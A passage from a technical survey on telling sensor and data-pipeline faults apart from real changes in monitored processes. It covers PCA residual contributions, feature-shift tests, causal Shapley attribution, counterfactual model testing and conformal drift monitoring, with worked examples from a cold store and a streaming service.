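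The real warming triggers only T², and the faults trigger only SPE. The residual space is a learned version of the relation Bx = 0, so real warming cancels out of it for the same reason. An SPE alarm can also come from a real change, though. If worse insulation adds 1.5 kW to the cooling power, the numbers are the same as in the third row.

### Contributions to the alarm

The last three columns of the table show each input's contribution, x̃ᵢ², to the SPE, which the software uses to find a suspect. When T1 is faulty, it contributes 4 of the total SPE of 6, so it is the obvious one to check.

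Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, proposed a different score. For each input, the software finds the correction that lowers the SPE the most. The reconstruction-based contribution (RBC) is the size of that drop:

RBCᵢ = x̃ᵢ² / cᵢᵢ

where cᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix C = I − PPᵀ. In the cold store this entry is 2/3 for every input, so the fault in T1 gives scores of 6, 1.5 and 1.5. Correcting T1 removes the whole SPE, while the best correction to either of the other inputs leaves 4.5.

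### Why healthy inputs look guilty

T2 works perfectly in the second row but still has a contribution of 1. This is smearing, which Jung reduced by limiting each network's inputs. PCA is prone to it because each residual mixes all the inputs. For T2,

x̃₂ = ⅔ T2 − ⅓ T1 + ⅓ E

so an error of 3 in T1 changes T2's residual by −1. The software has to use this formula before anyone knows which input is faulty, which makes smearing unavoidable. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues show that it also depends on how many components the engineer keeps. With a well-chosen number, it tends to be worst between inputs that normally move together. Those are the inputs an engineer most needs to tell apart.

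Smearing can make ordinary contributions point to the wrong input, however large the fault is. Alcala and Qin give an example with three inputs and a single residual direction. If the squared weights of the inputs in that direction are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.11, their contributions to any SPE are 64%, 25% and 11%, so the first input always gets the blame, whichever input is faulty.

RBC comes with a guarantee. If one sensor has an error so large that normal variation is negligible, no other input has a higher RBC. The proof is short. For an error of size f in input j, the scores are

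RBCⱼ = cⱼⱼ f² and RBCᵢ = cᵢⱼ² f² / cᵢᵢ

The SPE can never be negative, which requires cᵢᵢcⱼⱼ ≥ cᵢⱼ² for every pair of inputs. Dividing by cᵢᵢ gives RBCⱼ ≥ RBCᵢ.

However, the guarantee allows ties. In the example with one residual direction, the formula gives all three inputs the same score. RBC no longer singles out the wrong input, but it can't identify the faulty one either, because a single relation can show only that something is wrong.

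To test smaller errors, Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 faults of random size in a system with six sensors. Among the faults that the SPE detected, its ordinary contributions identified the right sensor in 78% of cases and RBC in 91%. With scores based on a combination of SPE and T², these rates rose to 95% and 98%.

### Two faults at once

The guarantee holds only when a single sensor is faulty. In the last row of the table, damp has made both thermometers read 3 °C high, but the working power meter has the largest contribution. It also has the highest RBC score, 6, compared with 1.5 for each thermometer.

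Van den Kerkhof and colleagues measured how often this happens. They simulated six sensors whose true values depended on three hidden factors, fitted the PCA model to 2,000 normal records, and generated 3,000 faulty records for each size of fault. For single faults, RBC did best. When errors were small, it beat the simpler approach of picking the sensor furthest from its own average, but both reached 100% accuracy when errors were large.

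They then gave two sensors the same error at the same time. The ordinary contributions to the SPE identified the faulty pair at most 7% of the time. Six sensors form 15 pairs, so a random guess would be right 6.7% of the time. Picking the sensors furthest from their averages did much better. The best of the contribution methods multiplies each residual by the input's own scaled value, xᵢx̃ᵢ, which makes it more like checking each sensor separately. For the two damp thermometers, this gives 3, 3 and 0, which is correct.

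The simulation needed three components, and RBC identified single faults less often when the model kept two or four. An engineer with real data doesn't know the right number.

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues therefore advise using all the inputs together to detect a problem, then looking at each one separately to find the cause, unless the components have a clear physical meaning. This advice suits a process that stays near its average, but it is less safe when the world may have changed. Suppose the room really has warmed to 7 °C and the power meter reads 1.5 kW high. The scaled readings are 3, 3 and 0, the same as in the earlier case, but now the thermometers are right. Looking at each input separately would wrongly identify the thermometers as faulty, while the SPE contributions would correctly identify the meter.

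### Newer models, same ambiguity

An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress a record and then reproduce it, can learn curved relations, whereas PCA can learn only straight-line ones. The network's reproduction error replaces the SPE. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) applies a method called ARCANA to such a network. ARCANA searches for a correction that changes few inputs and lets the network reproduce the corrected record well. This limits smearing if only a few inputs are wrong. But with the damp thermometers, changing the meter's reading takes half as much correction as changing both thermometers, so a search for the smallest correction would identify the meter as the faulty input.

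*Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) describes a simulation with 15 inputs in which RBC ranked the biased sensor first but also gave high scores to four others. The paper notes that a common technique for keeping the list of suspects short can't fully prevent this smearing either, and its method adds information about which inputs belong to the same part of the plant.

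Another way to explain an alarm is to replace one sensor's readings with normal ones and see how far the alarm score falls. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that the usual version ignores the other sensors when choosing the replacement, so it might combine T1 from a cold day with T2 from a warm one. The detector's score for such an impossible record means little. The paper's version chooses replacements that fit the other sensors' current readings. If one of those readings is faulty, however, the method will choose a replacement that fits the faulty reading.

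### Testing each input against the others

The methods above examine one record or a short period. Feature-shift localization compares a whole batch of new records with reference data to find which inputs have changed. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2020) presents such a method, designed to find hacked sensors. As in the earlier example of attacks on a water network, replayed readings can look normal on their own but don't match those of nearby sensors.

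Their test therefore asks whether the distribution of each input, given all the others, is the same as before:

q(xⱼ | all other inputs) = p(xⱼ | all other inputs)

where p describes the reference data and q the new data. Running a separate test for each of many sensors would be slow. Kulinski and colleagues fit one model to the old data and one to the new, and compare their slopes. The slope of log p(x) in the direction of xⱼ is the same as the slope of log p(xⱼ | all other inputs), because the two differ only by a term that doesn't depend on xⱼ. One calculation thus gives the slopes for every input, and the input with the largest average squared difference between old and new slopes is the main suspect.

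Kulinski and colleagues simulated 25 sensors, one of which might be hacked to replay old values. The method worked better when the other sensors' readings gave more information about the hacked sensor, as measured by mutual information, which is zero for unrelated quantities. When mutual information was 0.2, the method detected the attack and identified the right sensor 96% of the time, compared with 13% at 0.01. Testing each sensor separately detected almost no attacks.

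The results on real data were much worse. Kulinski and colleagues simulated attacks on household energy readings, gas sensors and daily COVID-19 deaths in ten US states. When they shuffled the records into random order, a version of the method with thresholds adjusted for changes over time found the right input in 96%, 75% and 45% of attacks. With the records in their original order, the figures were 1%, 2% and 0%. The data changed so much naturally that any threshold high enough to avoid flagging real change also missed the attacks. With the ordinary threshold, the method reported an attack every time. They conclude that telling harmless from hostile shifts is difficult and sometimes impossible without further assumptions.

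Smearing affects these tests too. When T1 breaks, the distribution of T2 given T1 also changes, so the method relies on T1 changing more, which isn't guaranteed. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Jakob and Hammer, 2020) makes a related distinction between inputs whose change no other input can explain and inputs that merely drift along with others. This narrows down which inputs might be faulty, but the change in the first group could still be a real change in the world.

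### Faster tests and their assumptions

Newer methods are faster and more sensitive. DataFix, from 2023, trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones, removes the inputs the classifier relies on most, and repeats this until the two sets look alike. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) replaces this search with a neural network trained on 1,350 datasets, each with up to a quarter of its inputs corrupted. The network can examine a new dataset without further training. It was about as accurate as DataFix and 36 times faster on average. On a table of 1,227 health traits, it took 2 minutes, while DataFix took 13 hours.

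Other work improves the underlying tests. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) compared several tests on a simulated change that altered the spread of an outcome but not its average. Three tests with simple models missed the change entirely. A test with a more flexible model detected it in 70% of runs, and in every run when the change was twice as large. Detecting such changes matters for monitoring because a failing sensor may become noisier without becoming biased. The test in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) detected a small simulated difference in 65% of runs, compared with 12% for an earlier test.

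None of this helps to decide whether a sensor or the world has changed. In the cold store, the tests would flag the power input whether the meter was faulty or the insulation had worsened. Barrabés and colleagues assume that the new data, before corruption, came from the same distribution as the reference data. Under that assumption every shifted input is corrupted, so a hot summer would count as a thermometer fault. The assumption is reasonable for two halves of one dataset, which they used to test the network, but for data from different years it rules out real change without checking for it.

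### One method, two kinds of cause

Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Anomalies in Critical Infrastructure using Model-Based Drift Explanations*, used one method to find both leaks and faulty sensors in a simulated water network with 29 pressure sensors, based on part of Limassol, Cyprus. After a drift detector finds when a change happened, the method trains a classifier to tell readings before that time from readings after it. The sensor that the classifier relies on most is the suspected location of the change.

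The best version identified faulty sensors almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.99. For leaks, it usually picked the sensor nearest to the leak. So the method might name the same sensor whether that sensor is faulty or a nearby pipe is leaking, and the water company would not know which to repair.

Comparing neighboring sensors can help distinguish a leak from a sensor fault. Vaquet and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how the network settles, a leak's effect shrinks exponentially with distance, so it also changes nearby readings, but by less. A sensor fault changes only that sensor's reading. The comparison is less useful when sensors are far apart, because a small leak might noticeably affect only the nearest one. The method was much less accurate at finding faulty sensors in a simulated power grid, where its F1 score was at most 0.66. The readings there were noisier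 because each point represented a single household.

Learned detectors can also confuse two real changes that need different responses. In *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026) trained four common detectors on simulated records of a steel mill's main product. When the mill later made rarer products, the detectors tended to flag them, as they did a failing bearing at one of the mill's stands. The researchers then adapted a model to each new period and tracked how much each sensor influenced its predictions. When the bearing failed, the influence of motor current and torque at that stand changed clearly. An automatic test of these changes also flagged two other stands, probably wrongly, so an expert still makes the final decision.

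### The shape of a change over time

The temperature of a large room cannot jump from one reading to the next, so a jump in the readings suggests a fault. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, uses patterns like this to sort changes in a stream of readings by their likely cause. Isolated spikes and stretches that exactly repeat earlier readings point to a fault in the data's path from the instrument to the software. A stuck value or growing noise points to a fault in the instrument. A level that moves at a plausible speed while the noise stays the same suggests a real change.

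Suppose the cold store can warm by at most 0.1 °C a minute. A recorded rise of 3 °C within one minute must then be a fault, while the same rise over half an hour could be real. Small jumps are harder to judge because noise hides how quickly they happened. In simulations, when jumps were twice as large as the noise's standard deviation, Klymenko's software correctly identified only 24% as instrument faults for a water tank and 12% for a heated vessel. For jumps five times as large as the standard deviation, it was right at least 97% of the time. Without a limit on how fast the real value could change, it never identified a jump as an instrument fault.

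The limit must also be correct. Klymenko added artificial changes to recordings from a real water-circulation rig, whose readings sometimes moved faster than the limit he had set. The software then attributed 24 of the 112 real level changes it detected to instrument faults. Some of the rig's sensors gave such coarse readings that exact repeats were normal, so the software couldn't treat repeats from those sensors as a sign of a fault.

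Slow changes offer no such clue. If a thermometer's reading rises by 0.01 °C a day, the record is the same whether the room is warming or the sensor is drifting. Klymenko proves that no test on that sensor alone can do better than chance, provided the process being measured could really change at least that fast. In the simulations, the software detected 207 sensor drifts, of which it attributed two to the instrument and classified 176 as real changes.

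A second sensor that measured how fast the true value was changing raised the score to 198 out of 213. Adding up its readings gives a separate estimate of the level, which drift in the first sensor can't affect. Random errors in this estimate grow only with the square root of time, while the first sensor's drift grows in proportion to time and eventually becomes detectable. The proof assumes that the second sensor's errors average out to zero. If that sensor has even a small constant error, the sum will also drift steadily, and the software could identify the wrong sensor as faulty. Klymenko's results also come from faults that he designed himself.

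Duration is less reliable as evidence. In the steel mill data, the bearing failure lasted as long as each new product, 500 records. Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas (2021), in *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance*, call duration critical for telling a fault from concept drift, but they don't test this. Their system predicts a turbine's power from the weather and shows experts how far the actual power differs. Four experts marked periods of drift in three years of data from 98 turbines. Ten standard drift detectors found between 32% and 82% of these periods, but only 26% to 57% of their alarms matched a marked period. The experts worked from graphs, without maintenance records, so some of their labels may be wrong.

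A recurring change can be easier to diagnose if its timing matches a known cause. A change that returns every winter suggests that weather is the cause, and one that begins whenever a nightly database update runs suggests that the pipeline is. Martinez and colleagues recommend training on a full year of data so that the model doesn't treat an ordinary season as unfamiliar. But faults can follow natural cycles too. A thermometer in direct sunlight every afternoon will read too high just when the air is warmest.

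## Tracing a shift through the data pipeline

Engineers usually have to infer a thermometer's faults from its readings. When the instrument is software, they can also inspect it directly, because each step can log what it did to each record. These logs are a different kind of evidence from the values that reach the model.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Visits by younger users suddenly drop in the logs behind the model, and the counts fit three explanations. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers temporarily changed the mix of visitors, the shop can wait. If a competitor's sale drew younger users away, the model needs retraining. If a change in a table's format, together with stale data, corrupted the counts, the shop has to repair its pipeline. Error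 logs and the age of the data could expose the pipeline fault, while a calendar of campaigns and news about competitors could support the other two explanations.

### What pipeline records reveal

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* relies on six kinds of record, which modern data tools can often supply.

| Record | What it reveals | A fault it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
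| Missing-value flag | Whether a field was empty before the pipeline filled it in | Users' ages stop arriving, and the pipeline substitutes a typical age |
| Join success flag | Whether the pipeline found a matching row in another table | User identifiers change format and no longer match the listening history |
| Snapshot age | How old a stored table was when the model used it | A nightly refresh fails, and the model receives last week's activity |
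| Processing lag | How far the pipeline was behind live events | A backlog leaves the last 20 minutes of taxi trips out of the averages |
| Version number | Which version of the code produced a row | New billing code reports amounts in a different unit |
| Stored source inputs | The raw values before the pipeline converted them | A payment code that used to mean "card" now becomes "cash" |

These records need care to interpret because one fault can show up in several of them. Suppose users' ages are missing in 19% of rows, and the join that supplies the ages fails in 10% of rows. The failed joins account for 10 of the 19 points. The other 9 points come from the 90% of rows where the join worked, so the age field has a separate problem that affects 10% of those rows. An engineer who counted missing ages across all rows might fix the join and wrongly expect no more ages to be missing.

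Normal values also vary with the calendar. A table that refreshes every Sunday is six days old on Saturday even when nothing is wrong, so engineers should compare its age with its age on earlier Saturdays. Processing lag often varies with the time of day.

Comparing stored source inputs with their converted values is the closest thing to a direct test of a conversion step, and it doesn't require reading the program's code. Suppose the recorded share of customers who pay by card falls from 60% to 40%. If each payment code still produces the same payment type as before, the conversion works, and the change must have come from further upstream, perhaps from the customers themselves. If the same codes now produce different types, the conversion has changed.

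However, the data can be wrong even when the records look normal. A join can succeed and still attach the wrong person's history. In focus groups that Leest and colleagues held, one team described a filter in its pipeline that had run without errors every time but excluded a quarter of the team's data. The team took a few months to notice.

A real change in the business can also produce abnormal records, even when no software has broken. If a streaming service suddenly gains many new subscribers whose profiles take a day to appear in the profile table, more joins will fail. The missing profiles still distort the model's inputs, but an engineer who looks for a recent bug in the join will not find one.

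### What teams keep

Teams often keep only some of these records. In five of the seven focus groups, practitioners tracked statistics such as the share of missing values in the inputs that reached their model. Only one group reported systematically recording how fresh its tables were. Two had pipeline software that automatically graphed how data flowed from source tables to model inputs. One team used such a graph to quickly trace a drop in sample size to a particular filter. A team without one had "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change where the source data entered the system.

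Teams kept version numbers, but one practitioner said that nobody automatically compared them with alerts, even though a configuration change at the time of a sharp shift would be an obvious lead. The same practitioner's team acted on a shift only when several signals moved together, such as an input's missing-value rate and the model's predictions. This reduced false alarms, but a rule based on missing values would not catch Google's error code of −1, which looked like an ordinary number.

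### Swapping old mechanisms for new ones

Logs may show that several things changed at once. To find out how much each contributed, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph splits the joint distribution of all variables into separate parts:

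P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | direct causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | direct causes of Xₙ)

Each part is a mechanism, the rule that generates one variable from its direct causes. If a variable has no causes in the graph, its mechanism is its distribution. The method estimates every mechanism from reference data and again from current data. It then replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and measures how much each replacement changes the quantity of interest.

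The streaming company can use this when listeners have lost interest and the join has also failed. In the reference data, 90% of users are active and every join works. In the current data, 75% are active, which the company knows from the raw listening events stored before the join, and 40% of joins fail at random, so the share recorded as active falls from 90% to 45%. How much each cause contributes to the drop depends on which one the company replaces first.

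| Order of replacement | Share recorded as active | Points due to listening | Points due to the join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listening, then join | 90% → 75% → 45% | 15 | 30 |
| Join, then listening | 90% → 54% → 45% | 9 | 36 |
| Average of the two | | 12 | 33 |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. They always add up to the total change, here 45 points. A mechanism that makes no difference in any order gets zero.

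The causal graph also helps with smearing, because Budhathoki and colleagues compare each variable's distribution given only its direct causes, whereas the tests in the previous section used all the other inputs. A failed join changes how recorded activity depends on listening events but not how the events arise, so the method doesn't attribute the shift to the events.

Chance differences between two samples would give a small score even to a mechanism that has not changed. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore pool the old and new records, mark each with its period, and test whether the period still helps predict a variable once its direct causes are known. If it doesn't, they treat the variable's mechanism as unchanged and give it a score of zero.

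The same idea can explain a change in a model's performance. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides the change among the mechanisms that shifted, so a mechanism that shifted without affecting performance is assigned zero. The method requires known outcomes from both periods, which a company often lacks when an alarm first sounds.

Averaging over all orders takes a lot of computation in larger systems. According to *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024), the number of combinations to estimate doubles with each extra mechanism. With ten mechanisms, there are 1,024 combinations to estimate, compared with nine for a method that replaces the mechanisms in one fixed order.

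*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) reports further problems with using the Shapley method on sales data. The research team, at Amazon, includes two of the method's inventors. With about 30 daily observations per period, the scores were often too unstable to use. A graph of 34 quantities took minutes to analyze, and a wrong or missing arrow could lead to the wrong cause. The team also objects to averaging over different orders, arguing that when one quantity affects another, only the order that follows the arrows makes causal sense. For the streaming company, that would mean assigning 15 points to listening and 30 to the join, instead of 12 and 33. The join is the main cause either way, but in a closer case the choice of order could change which cause looks larger.

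### Causal graphs from software

Causal graphs are often hard to establish. For example, nobody has a complete one for why people stop listening to music. A data pipeline's graph is easier to draw because engineers built the pipeline and know which step feeds which. Paleyes, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dataflow graphs as complete causal graphs* that some programming styles produce this graph automatically. In flow-based programming, developers build a system from isolated steps and explicit connections between them, so no connection can stay hidden.

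They tested the idea on a small program that processes car insurance claims. In one experiment, they broke the step that classifies claims by complexity, so it marked every low-value claim as simple. Payouts changed, and the stream of simple claims, which comes directly out of the broken step, had the highest Shapley score. In the other experiment, they left the program alone and raised the amounts that customers claimed by 50%. The incoming claims had the highest score, 0.20, and the next highest was 0.06. Thirty repetitions of each experiment with different random data gave consistent results. *Causal fault localisation in dataflow systems* (Paleyes, 2023) followed up with demonstrations on three current dataflow engines.

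These experiments separate a bug inside the program from a change in its inputs, which is close to, but not quite the same as, separating measurement faults from real change. If a web form started sending amounts in the wrong currency, the incoming claims would also receive the highest score, because the graph covers only the program and not the form.

### ML System Maps

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* extends the graph beyond the software. It proposes ML System Maps, which connect a causal graph of the data pipeline, the models and the application that uses their predictions to a graph of the outside world. A map contains three kinds of variable:

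- Data variables are values that the system produces, such as recorded activity or a prediction.
- Modulators are conditions that affect how a step works, such as the age of a table or the version of a model.
- Random variables are quantities in the world, such as how much people really listen. The system can observe them only through data variables.

The paper's example is a company that predicts which customers are likely to leave, decides which of them to contact, and uses another model to rank the offers it could send. When the ranking shifts, the company asks three questions in order and answers each one using scores such as Shapley values.

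The company first identifies which subsystem, and so which team, is responsible, using a simple graph of only the final output of each subsystem. If the decisions about whom to contact have changed while the predictions behind them are stable, the cause is in the application, perhaps a new contact policy. The ranking model then receives data on different customers than before, although neither it nor the pipeline has a fault. If recorded activity gets the highest score instead, the company investigates the data pipeline.

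Next, the company asks which component of that subsystem could have caused the shift. The detailed pipeline graph includes every intermediate step, along with modulators such as the rate of parsing errors. If a modulator scores highest, the company has found the cause and can stop. If an intermediate value scores highest, the company knows where to look, but a person has to find out what went wrong. If the earliest value to enter the pipeline scores highest, the shift could have come from a fault at that point or from the outside world.

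The company waits until this point to ask whether a natural change could explain the shift. It now treats recorded activity as a stand-in for real activity and looks at what causes real activity in the outside world. If a fall in service quality explains the drop, the company still has to check whether the problem has passed before it retrains anything. If the score is assigned to activity itself and not to any of its known causes, the outcome is "cannot determine". The pipeline might have a fault that nobody recorded, or customers might have responded to something missing from the map, such as a new product feature.

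That last outcome is a strength of the design, because most of the detectors in earlier sections always return a suspected cause. The order of the questions also makes sense, since a company can check its own pipeline more easily than the outside world. But the third answer depends heavily on the second. Recorded activity can stand in for real activity only if the pipeline is working, and the company can rule out only the faults its map covers. If an unlisted logging bug coincided with a service outage, the map could lead the company to attribute the whole drop to the outage.

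The paper is a proposal with invented scenarios and no evaluation. Its research agenda includes tests on simulated systems, case studies in real companies and a comparison of attribution algorithms. To use the method, a company would need to trace individual records from their source to the final decision, whereas current tools mostly track whole tables or columns. None of the teams in the focus groups used causal graphs of this kind in production.

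### Reproducing a fault on old records

Once a company knows which faults have occurred, it still needs to know how much they matter. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by the same research group, offers a way to estimate this before current outcomes arrive. Importance weighting treats every shift as a real change, and optimal transport treats every shift as a change in the recording process, as described earlier. The new method uses pipeline records to reproduce both kinds of change on reference data, where the outcomes are known. It has four steps:

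1. Compare pipeline records from the two periods to find which operations changed and by how much.
2. Apply the same faults to the reference data.
3. Reweight the reference records so that variables unaffected by the faults occur as often as they do now.
4. Run the model on the altered records and calculate its score from the known outcomes and the weights.

The streaming company's mixed case shows how this works for a failed join. According to the join success flags, 40% of current joins fail, compared with none in the reference data. Among the current rows where the join worked, 25% of users are inactive. If joins fail at random, these rows represent all current users, so the company can use them to calculate the weights. Inactive users made up 10% of the reference data, so each inactive user gets a weight of 25/10 = 2.5. Each active user gets 75/90, or about 0.83. The company then sets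 activity to zero in a random 40% of the reference rows. The table shows the result for every 100 users.

| | In reference data | After reweighting | Recorded as zero | Recorded as zero and will leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inactive users | 10 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Active users | 90 | 75 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 55 | 18 |

The last column uses the known outcomes, in which 60% of inactive users and 10% of active ones leave. In total, 22.5 of the 100 reweighted users leave. The simple model predicts that all 55 recorded zeros will leave and is right about 18 of them, so

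F1 = 2 × 18 / (55 + 22.5) = 0.46

This matches the true score in the earlier example. The company can also estimate the gain from fixing the join. It keeps the weights, leaves out the simulated failures, and gets a score of 0.63, so the repair would improve the score by 0.17.

The other five faults need different treatment in the second step. For a missing field, the method blanks the field as often as it is currently missing, then fills it in as the live pipeline would. For a stale table, it retrieves a stored version as old as the table usually is on that day of the week. For processing lag, it removes the most recent events and recalculates the averages. When a conversion has changed, it learns from current records what each source input now produces, then applies the new conversion to the old inputs. When a software update has changed several conversions together, it does the same for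 the share of rows that the new version handles.

The third step is the least reliable. If joins fail mainly for new accounts, the successful rows no longer represent all users. A stale table may leave no good rows, because every user's activity is out of date. The company then has to reweight by other variables, such as age or country, and would miss a loss of interest among users of the same age in the same country. The method also cannot reproduce the behavior of kinds of users missing from the reference data.

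### How accurate the estimates were

The researchers tested the method on twelve datasets from TableShift, a collection for studying how model performance is affected by changes such as a new region or a different source of hospital admissions. They varied how much the reference and current populations differed. They also used three datasets that run over time, covering music subscriptions, New York taxi trips and loans. They then added faults of the six kinds and compared each estimate with the model's actual performance.

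The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing. The fourth and fifth rows give the error when half of the method was left out.

| How performance was estimated | TableShift | Music subscriptions | Loans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Optimal transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
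| Reproduce only the population change | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Reproduce only the fault | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Reproduce both | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Reproducing both changes gave the smallest error on all three, but the size of the benefit varied. For loans, the full method was only 0.15 points better than optimal transport, which needs no pipeline records. On TableShift, it was less than one point better than importance weighting, which may be too little to change a company's decision.

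For music subscriptions, most of the change in accuracy came from the users, so reproducing the missing values alone barely helped. For taxi trips, the pipeline fault mattered more. When the researchers changed how the pipeline converted an input, importance weighting was almost as inaccurate as assuming no change. Reproducing only the fault removed about 85% of the error, and also reproducing the population change raised this to about 90%.

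The full method was not always the most accurate. For loans with missing values, assuming no change estimated the F1 score more accurately, with an error of 2.90 points against 3.39. When a conversion had changed, reproducing only the fault estimated F1 slightly better. For music subscriptions with stale data, importance weighting was marginally better at estimating how well the model ranked users by risk.

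Estimates of the gain from a repair improved more consistently. Taking the population change into account lowered the average error for every dataset, type of fault and performance measure in the results. On TableShift with missing values, the error in the estimated accuracy gain was 0.47 points, compared with 0.63 when the researchers reproduced only the fault. The errors for accuracy and F1 grew as the two populations became more different.

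All these results assume a correct diagnosis. The researchers simulated the faults, so they knew which ones were present, and they gave the method that information along with every record it needed. The experiments therefore test how well the method estimates the effects of known faults, not whether a company could have identified them. The population changes are less certain than the faults because they were already in the data, and some may actually be changes in how an organization collected its records.

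In another experiment, closer to real conditions, the researchers added four faults at once and identified only some of them. An unidentified fault harms the estimates in two ways, because the method doesn't reproduce it and also treats the corrupted values as reliable when calculating the weights. The average error fell with each additional fault identified. With only one of the four identified, the estimates of current performance were better than those from importance weighting for every dataset and measure. This is encouraging for companies with incomplete records, but the researchers did not test the effect of identifying the wrong fault.

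### Five faults in a music service

The paper ends with a twelve-week example using the music data and a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. The researchers added five faults that changed over time: missing ages, failed profile joins, stale activity data, wrongly converted payment codes and an update that changed the units of money.

In week 6, the most conspicuous alert was for the profile join, which was failing for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have gained little. The wrong payment codes did the most damage, so fixing them first would have helped more.

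By week 9, the change in monetary units was by far the most harmful fault. The full method identified fixing it as the best repair, though it underestimated the gain. A version that left out the population change predicted that the same repair would make the model slightly worse. A fault's effect can depend on which users the model now serves, so engineers need to know how the population has changed even if they only want to rank repairs.

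In week 12, refreshing the stale activity data would have made them more accurate but lowered the F1 score. The model would have made fewer false predictions of leaving but missed more of the people who did leave. We therefore can't conclude that a repair was a mistake because one score fell, or that the data are right because a score rose after retraining.

The method missed the sharpest decline, in week 8. It occurred even without the added faults and coincided with a near doubling of the share of subscribers who left. The researchers did not establish its cause. If subscribers with the same age, payment method and listening habits had become more likely to leave, the inputs would have looked normal and every join could have succeeded. The company would have learned of the change only when the outcomes arrived.

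## What later outcomes reveal about the cause

Once outcomes arrive, a company can check its assumption that the relation between recorded inputs and outcomes still holds. At the streaming company, this check would help to tell a failed join from a real loss of interest. If the join failed, fewer of the users with a recorded zero would leave than if they had really lost interest.

An ordinary test repeated every day as new outcomes arrive keeps producing false alarms. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a test that can run indefinitely with a limited chance of ever raising a false alarm.

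### Betting against "no change"

The test first gives each record a score for how strange it is, usually the size of the model's error. It then ranks the new score among the *n* earlier ones to get a conformal p-value:

p = [ number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores ] / (n + 1)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the new score counts as equal to itself. If the electricity forecaster has 99 earlier errors and 4 of them are larger than today's, p is between 0.04 and 0.05. If nothing has changed, today's error is equally likely to take any rank, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the forecasts have got worse, small p-values become common.

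The software bets on this. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each record by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where it chooses ε = −1, 0 or 1 before it sees p. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so no strategy can expect to make money. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is a martingale, and one built this way is a conformal test martingale. WATCH spreads its wealth over the three bets and moves it towards those that have paid off.

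If nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. Setting the alarm threshold at 100 times the starting value therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long the test runs. After a drastic change, with p-values near 0, a bet on small p-values would multiply the wealth by almost 1.5 with each record, taking it from its starting value past the threshold in about 12 records.

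*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out a weakness in the usual version, which adds each new score to the pool used for later comparisons. After 99 bad days, half of the forecaster's pool would come from the bad period, and the next bad day's p-value would average about 0.25 instead of nearly 0. The paper favors comparing every new score with a fixed reference set, with a penalty to allow for chance errors in that set.

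### Adapting to a new population

Prinster and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from age. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, the errors change and an ordinary martingale raises an alarm, though the model still works. WATCH avoids this by weighting each earlier score by p_now(x)/p_ref(x), the same ratio as in importance weighting, so that it compares the new patients' errors mainly with those of earlier patients of similar age.

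A second martingale scores only the inputs, each by its distance from similar earlier inputs. When this martingale's wealth passes a threshold, WATCH starts the weighting. The two martingales together also provide a diagnosis. In the table, "outcome alarm" means an alarm from the weighted martingale.

| What happened | Input alarm | Outcome alarm | WATCH's diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More young adults arrive | Yes | No | Mild covariate shift, no need to retrain |
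| Patients are much older than those in the training data | Yes | Yes | Extreme covariate shift |
| A new microbe makes children severely ill | No | Yes | Concept shift |

An outcome alarm means the relation has changed or the weights are wrong. In one simulation, WATCH raised an alarm when a simple classifier estimated the weights poorly, but not when a neural network estimated them under the same shift. If the population and the relation change together, both alarms go off, but the diagnosis includes only the population change.

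The absence of an alarm is also only weak evidence that the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), which proposes a related test, notes that this relation can change without affecting the scores. For example, a forecaster that used to predict 2 megawatts too low and now predicts 2 megawatts too high still has errors of the same size.

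### How WATCH performed

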